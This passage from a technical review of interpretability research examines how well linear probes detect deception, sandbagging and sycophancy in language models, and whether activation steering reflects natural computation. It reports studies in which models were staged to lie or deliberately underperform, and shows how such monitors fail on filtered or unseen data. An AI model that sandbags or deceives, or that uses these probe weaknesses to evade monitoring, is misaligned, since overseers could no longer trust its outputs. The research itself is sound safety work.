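The probes failed on other collections too. One probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions in one collection and none of the harmful requests in another. A badly placed cut-off could explain the missed harmful requests, but not why the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless instructions.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result for probes that detect malicious intent. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had learned only those words should fall to 0.5, which is chance level. Because the probe's ranking almost completely reversed instead, the edited texts must still have differed in some way that it picked up.

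*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how well probes detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy and bias when the text doesn't spell out the behaviour. The text often reveals it, for example when the system prompt tells the model to underperform or the model mentions the plan in its reasoning. Filtering out such passages lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

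The probes did worse on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. For bias, the AUROC fell from 0.74 on the unfiltered data to 0.58. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Both the model and the text changed, so part of the drop may come from differences in how the new models represent the behaviour.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the probe is for. A system prompt that tells a model to underperform is good evidence of sandbagging, and a probe used for monitoring may as well rely on it if such prompts will appear in its inputs. But a person could find the same evidence by reading the text. The result is evidence against the stronger claim that the probe has found the model's own representation of sandbagging, which should also be active when the text doesn't mention sandbagging.

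### Deception probes that reverse the order

Probes for deception are harder to test than probes for high stakes, because few real conversations come with reliable labels for whether a model was lying. Researchers therefore stage situations in which a model has a reason to deceive. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested probes for Llama-3.3-70B this way and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In some scenarios, the model plays a role that gives it an opportunity to lie. In others, it acts as a trader who has used insider information and must report on the trade, or it deliberately underperforms on some tasks. These results show that a probe can transfer between staged situations, but they don't measure how well it works on ordinary conversations.

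Probes did much worse on the same material when they were trained on smaller models. In five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of three scenarios had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples of that scenario, but 0.468 on the other two. Probes trained on roleplaying ranked the sandbagging answers in the wrong order, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The models read answers written by Llama-3.3-70B, which may have made the task harder.

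The format of the answers is one possible cause. The roleplaying answers are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging answers are responses to multiple-choice questions. If a formatting feature correlates with lying in the first set and with honesty in the second, the probe will reverse the ranking of honest and dishonest answers, as happened in the two-number example when the style difference was large.

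A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B partly supports this explanation. It replaced every sandbagging answer with one fixed sentence that stated the chosen option. This raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averages activations over the whole answer, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 for a probe that uses only the last four tokens. The form of the answer clearly matters, but the fixed sentence also removes the model's reasoning, so the experiment can't show that format caused the reversal.

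Another possible cause is that deception covers several behaviours with little in common. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) divides it into 16 types, including evasion, hoaxes and forgery, with a separate probe for each. On synthetic test sets, the matching probe beat a general baseline for 12 of the 16 types but was among the three best probes for only eight. In Checkervarty's terms, deception looks more like instruction following than high stakes, since examples of one type do little to cover the others.

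Detectors trained on a model's own lies still do much worse on types of lie they weren't trained on. Anthropic got open models to lie in 12 settings, then trained the same models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. These detectors were retrained models rather than probes, but the result suggests that a mismatch between the model that wrote the examples and the model under study isn't the main obstacle.

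### Selecting the components that transfer

When a probe does badly on new data, the activations may still contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for this information in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on roleplaying and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the trader's reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. (The reversed result for the same model, 0.157, came from an earlier layer, so this pair of datasets doesn't always produce a reversal.) They also tested the probes on whether the trader would later deny having used the inside information, but the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

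Their method limits which directions the probe can use:

1. Find the 100 main directions in which activations vary across the roleplaying examples. These are the principal components.
2. Select a small subset of these components.
3. Describe each example only by its position along the selected components, and train the probe on the roleplaying labels as before.

To see how well this could work, Yoo and Skapars first selected components using labelled examples from the new scenario. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on that scenario. The probe's weights still came only from the roleplaying data. With about 15 components, the AUROC on new examples reached 0.929 for insider trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging, compared with 0.936 and 0.869 for probes trained directly on those scenarios. The roleplaying data therefore contained nearly enough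 information to match the directly trained probes, but an ordinary probe put too much weight on components that didn't transfer.

A developer wouldn't have those labels, so Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components by their meaning. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight roleplaying examples at either end, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave a 6 to a component that contrasts denying or deflecting with providing details. A component that the ordinary probe relied on heavily got a 3, because it depended mostly on surface cues such as an explicit "No". No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.

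| Components used | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the new scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap for insider trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging. The improvement didn't come just from using fewer components, because the 19 components with the largest variance did much worse in both scenarios. The method is promising, but the evidence comes from one model and one training set, with only 59 honest and 172 deceptive examples. Yoo and Skapars also didn't remove the selected components while the model was running, so it isn't clear that the model uses them as the descriptions suggest.

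Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. The probes were trained only on synthetic messages, to protect customers' privacy, and then tested on real ones. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features kept much more of their accuracy on real messages than probes that used raw activations. A smaller language model trained for the task matched the autoencoder probes at finding each item's exact boundaries and did better at finding at least half of each item.

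Goodfire was surprised by the autoencoder's advantage, because earlier studies had mostly found that autoencoder features generalise no better than raw activations, or worse. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in those studies, and many of the messages were in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well. Personal details are easier to define than deception, and a phone number looks much the same in a synthetic message as in a real one. Success at detecting personal details is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for deception.

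## What interventions outside the natural range of activations show

Researchers often confirm a concept vector by steering with it, as in the earlier tests of emotion and colour vectors, but this may not show how the model processes natural inputs. If adding a "fear" vector makes a model write fearfully, that seems to be causal evidence, which a high AUROC can't provide. However, steering usually produces an activation that no input would cause and that the later layers weren't trained to handle. The model may then produce the expected output through a computation that it doesn't use when it reads a frightening story. Similarly, a pixel pattern that never occurs in photographs could activate the fur detector.

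### Divergent activations and hidden pathways

Let S_K be the set of activations that natural inputs of class K produce at some layer. If a researcher alters an activation to make the network treat the input as class K, Grant and colleagues call the result ĥ divergent when it lies outside S_K. The earlier disc example showed how copying coordinates from one activation to another can cause this. Grant and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any convex region of natural activations except a box aligned with the axes.

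Some divergence from the natural range is harmless. If the next layer computes only h₁ − h₂, adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂ changes nothing that the rest of the network receives. More generally, a change v is harmless to a later computation ψ if ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every relevant activation h. A change can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a number. Replacing 3 with 5 then makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other values. But whether a change is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. Adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂ preserves their difference but changes what each contributes, so it could mislead someone studying h₁ by itself.

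The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. These are units, directions or circuits that are silent on natural inputs but become active under an intervention and affect the output. In their example, an activation has four numbers, which feed into three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of natural input. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show the result of adding this vector to the B activations.

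| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds both times, and the new scores match those of natural A inputs. But the first success comes entirely from u₃, which is 0 for every natural input, while the second uses u₁, as some natural A inputs do. Someone who looked only at the outputs couldn't distinguish the two cases.

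Grant and colleagues then move the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. The score falls to 0, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the effect. The check doesn't clearly show this, because the second steered activation's score also falls to 0, although that activation never used the hidden pathway. For both, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network doesn't classify this average as A. A difference of means shifts B's average to this same point, so this method can steer towards an activation that the network doesn't classify as the target concept.

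A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Suppose a further layer outputs the highest-scoring of three answers. A scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, B always scores 0.25, and C scores u₃ + c − 1, where c depends on the context. On natural inputs, u₃ is 0, so C can't win unless c exceeds 1.25. After steering the first B input, u₃ is 0.5 and C wins once c exceeds 0.75. The problem wouldn't show up in an experiment with c below 0.75, but at c = 1 the same steering would produce C, which no natural input produces in that context. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the altered activations diverge.

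### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose applies to distributed alignment search (DAS). This method looks for a part of activation space that stands for a variable, such as the position of a name in a sentence. It learns a change of coordinates such that copying certain coordinates from one input's activation to another's changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The usual training objective, L_DAS, rewards only the right output. Grant and colleagues add a penalty:

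L = L_DAS + ε(½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*))

Here h* is the average of natural activations that have the values intended for ĥ after the change, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy.

They tested a modified version on artificial data with ten classes. This version penalised only the directions that matter for the output and left out L_DAS. The distance between altered and natural activations along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The modified version also did better when they learned the coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across these runs, differences in divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the second group.

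This is useful evidence that divergence can harm generalisation, but the modified version has worked only in simple artificial settings. The penalty also reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target h* may also be a problem because it is an average, and in their example the average of class A isn't recognisable as A.

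### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described such a pathway. The paper studies a form of patching that runs a network on two inputs and replaces one activation's position along a unit vector v with the other's. In its toy network, an input x produces the hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x and comes entirely from the third number.

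The first number in the activation vector never affects the output, and the second is 0 for every input. Yet patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 can give the result a researcher would hope to see if v encoded x. When patching from x = 5 into x = 1, the activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The vector v combines a disconnected direction, along which activations differ between the inputs but don't affect the output, with a dormant direction, along which activations could affect the output but don't differ between inputs. Patching along v uses the difference along the disconnected direction to move the activation along the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues expect such combinations in many language-model layers, because the hidden part of a typical layer has many directions that its output weights ignore.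 They report examples in GPT-2 and in a task about recalling facts. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but dispute the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that later weights ignore and checking whether patching still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which everyone agrees is correct. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a good direction. Wu and colleagues argue that natural activations will usually vary partly along directions that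 later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may include some of that variation.

This counterexample depends on using the shortened vector. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescaled such vectors to length 1. Patching along the rescaled vector gives 5, so the good direction passes, contrary to their claim that rescaling would make the problem worse. The bad direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, because only one direction affects this network's output and both vectors leave the same remainder. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

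Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from real models. One task gives GPT-2 an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 gets 91.6% of such sentences right. Patching along the supposedly illusory directions changed the answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, compared with rates of around 85% in Wu and colleagues' own work on another model. They regard the 4.2% rate as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, how much the patch reduced the gap between the two names' scores.

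The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2 that passed further checks, and they say that patching isn't inherently unfit for interpretability. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues are right that a network's response to a patch is a fact about the network. But a description of how the toy network ordinarily computes x is false if it relies on the second number, whether or not anyone calls it an illusion. Moving along a dormant direction is divergence under Grant and colleagues' definition, because natural activations don't vary along it.

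### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the changes that a model's own activations undergo. For English-to-Spanish translation, they gave the model prompts containing ten examples, such as "dog" with "perro", followed by a new word. They averaged the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, over 45 of these prompts. The result is a kind of steering vector called a function vector. They also shuffled the translations within a prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task. Adding the function vector while the model reads a shuffled prompt should restore translation.

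If the vector works by recreating the model's natural state at that layer, it should still work when scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations, and so should copying the correct prompt's activation into that layer. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on two selected pairs of model and task, with 64 new prompts for each pair. Qwen2.5-7B had to change present-tense verbs to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate.

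They measured each intervention's effect by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they copied the correct prompt's final-token activation into the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. The table gives the other effects as a share of the reference effect.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
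|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Copying the correct prompt's activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Average natural difference, enlarged to the function vector's size | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same size | 18% | −32% |

At their usual size, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Both predictions failed. The natural activation, which certainly belongs to the target task, had almost no effect when copied into one layer, while a much larger vector had a large effect.

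When the vectors are the same size, their direction still matters, but not in the same way in both models. Llama responded strongly only to the right function vector. In Qwen, the vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one, so success with the right vector alone would have been poor evidence that it encoded the past tense. The enlarged average difference is a difference of means between correct and shuffled prompts, so of these vectors it is the most similar to how concept vectors are usually constructed. It worked about as well as the function vector in Qwen but barely at all in Llama.

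Shih and colleagues also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. This suggests that the model had not quickly turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, since the effect should then have survived earlier subtraction.

The researchers may have made their comparison too early in the network. They added the vectors after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied the vectors seem to sit later, in blocks 16 to 18 in Qwen and block 13 in Llama. The model may not yet have assembled the task information at the final token, which would explain why copying the natural activation did so little. A comparison at the layers where the heads write their output might find a much smaller gap in size. Shih and colleagues acknowledge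 that the relevant state could exist elsewhere or form later. They also chose settings where steering worked well, so the two results show how some successful steering works but not how common such cases are.

### Following a curve through natural activations

A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, but natural activations may lie along a curve. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week roughly in a ring. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday would be 0.90 from the centre, much closer to the ring.

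Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steer along the curve instead:

1. Run questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" through the model and record the activations at layer 28.
2. Reduce each activation to its position along 64 main directions, and average the activations for each correct answer.
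3. Fit a smooth curve s(u) through these averages in their known order, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months.
4. Move from one answer to another along the curve, and replace the model's activation with each point in turn.

If u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the starting and final answers on the curve, and t runs from 0 to 1, the two paths are

straight line: (1 − t)·s(u₀) + t·s(u₁)

curve: s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

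Wurgaft and colleagues fit another curve through the model's natural output probabilities and measure how far the steered outputs are from it. The distance between a steered output p and a natural output q is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when the two are identical. At each point along the steering path, they measure the distance to the nearest point on the output curve, and they add up these distances over the whole path.

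| Task | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The outputs stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural ones along the curve than along the straight line. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve. On the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

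The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path through natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the path of activations they found, compared with 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%. This suggests that the curve's shape matters to the model's outputs, although the search was confined to 32 of the directions used to fit the curve.

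Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, steered Llama-3.2-1B as it read lists of random numbers from a bell curve and predicted the next one. They tried to move the average of its predictions from 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering along a straight line also increased the model's uncertainty, so predictions centred on 500 were spread much too widely. Steering along a fitted curve largely preserved the spread. The model's predictions also widened for a while when the numbers in the list actually switched from around 300 to around 700, so a wide spread isn't unnatural in itself.

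Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that fitting a curve requires labelled averages and an order known in advance. Their alternative learns distances between activations from differences in the model's outputs. On the same four tasks, its outputs were more natural for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural for letters and ages. It also reached the target answer more decisively, partly because it replaced the whole activation while the other methods changed only 64 directions. The weekday result is based on only 49 distinct facts, each phrased in 21 ways.

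Weekdays and ages are convenient because their order is known and the answer is the next word. Wurgaft and colleagues haven't tested the method on refusal, sycophancy or other concepts that affect whole passages. Staying on the curve also doesn't guarantee a natural activation, because the curve runs through averages and interpolates between them. Staying on it makes large departures from natural activations less likely, but gives little evidence about whether a particular hidden pathway becomes active.

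### Where a straight line is enough

Straight-line steering is a reasonable choice when the model represents a concept along a single direction. Wurgaft and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues, who found that steering in such cases raises the concept's log-probability in proportion to the steering strength. A straight line can also work for small steps when the natural activations lie on a curve, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

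Xu and colleagues measured this range in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the probabilities of paired answers that did and didn't express a concept, to separate the model's preference for the concept from its ability to give a valid answer. At small steering strengths, the log-odds of the concept rose roughly linearly, and the ability to answer stayed near its maximum. At larger strengths, the preference levelled off and the model lost coherence, as described earlier. This gives researchers a practical check, but valid answers can't rule out a hidden pathway. In Grant and colleagues' example, steering through u₃ still gave an ordinary score.

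A straight line may also be enough when only the endpoint matters. The straight and curved paths from Monday to Thursday start and end at the same activations, so they differ only in between. The curve isn't needed to get the answer "Thursday", but a researcher needs it to study what lies between the two days.

### From causing a behaviour to explaining it

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour under the conditions tested. This is enough for someone who only wants to change a model's output. To show that the model normally uses the direction, a researcher needs evidence about how later computation responds to the values along it that occur on natural inputs.

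Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed only the model's internal record of the part of the state that depended on the order of the moves, leaving the written text alone. If the change merely favoured a particular answer, the next move shouldn't matter, but if it changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the new state. The model did so 80% of the time in one system of moves and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when the researchers made the same kind of change in random directions. When they kept the edited state and swapped the next move, the answer changed accordingly.

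They then applied a function vector to the first system. The vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the direct edit's rate, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that stored the state. The two interventions would have looked much the same from their outputs alone.

Few concepts have an update rule as clear as this one, so the test is hard to repeat for fear or deception. Removing a direction and checking whether the behaviour weakens works for more concepts, and it gives more direct evidence about normal use than adding a large vector does. But removal can also push activations outside their natural range, so it needs to be compared with control changes of equal size. In Khan and colleagues' experiment on tweets, such controls accounted for most of the apparent effect.
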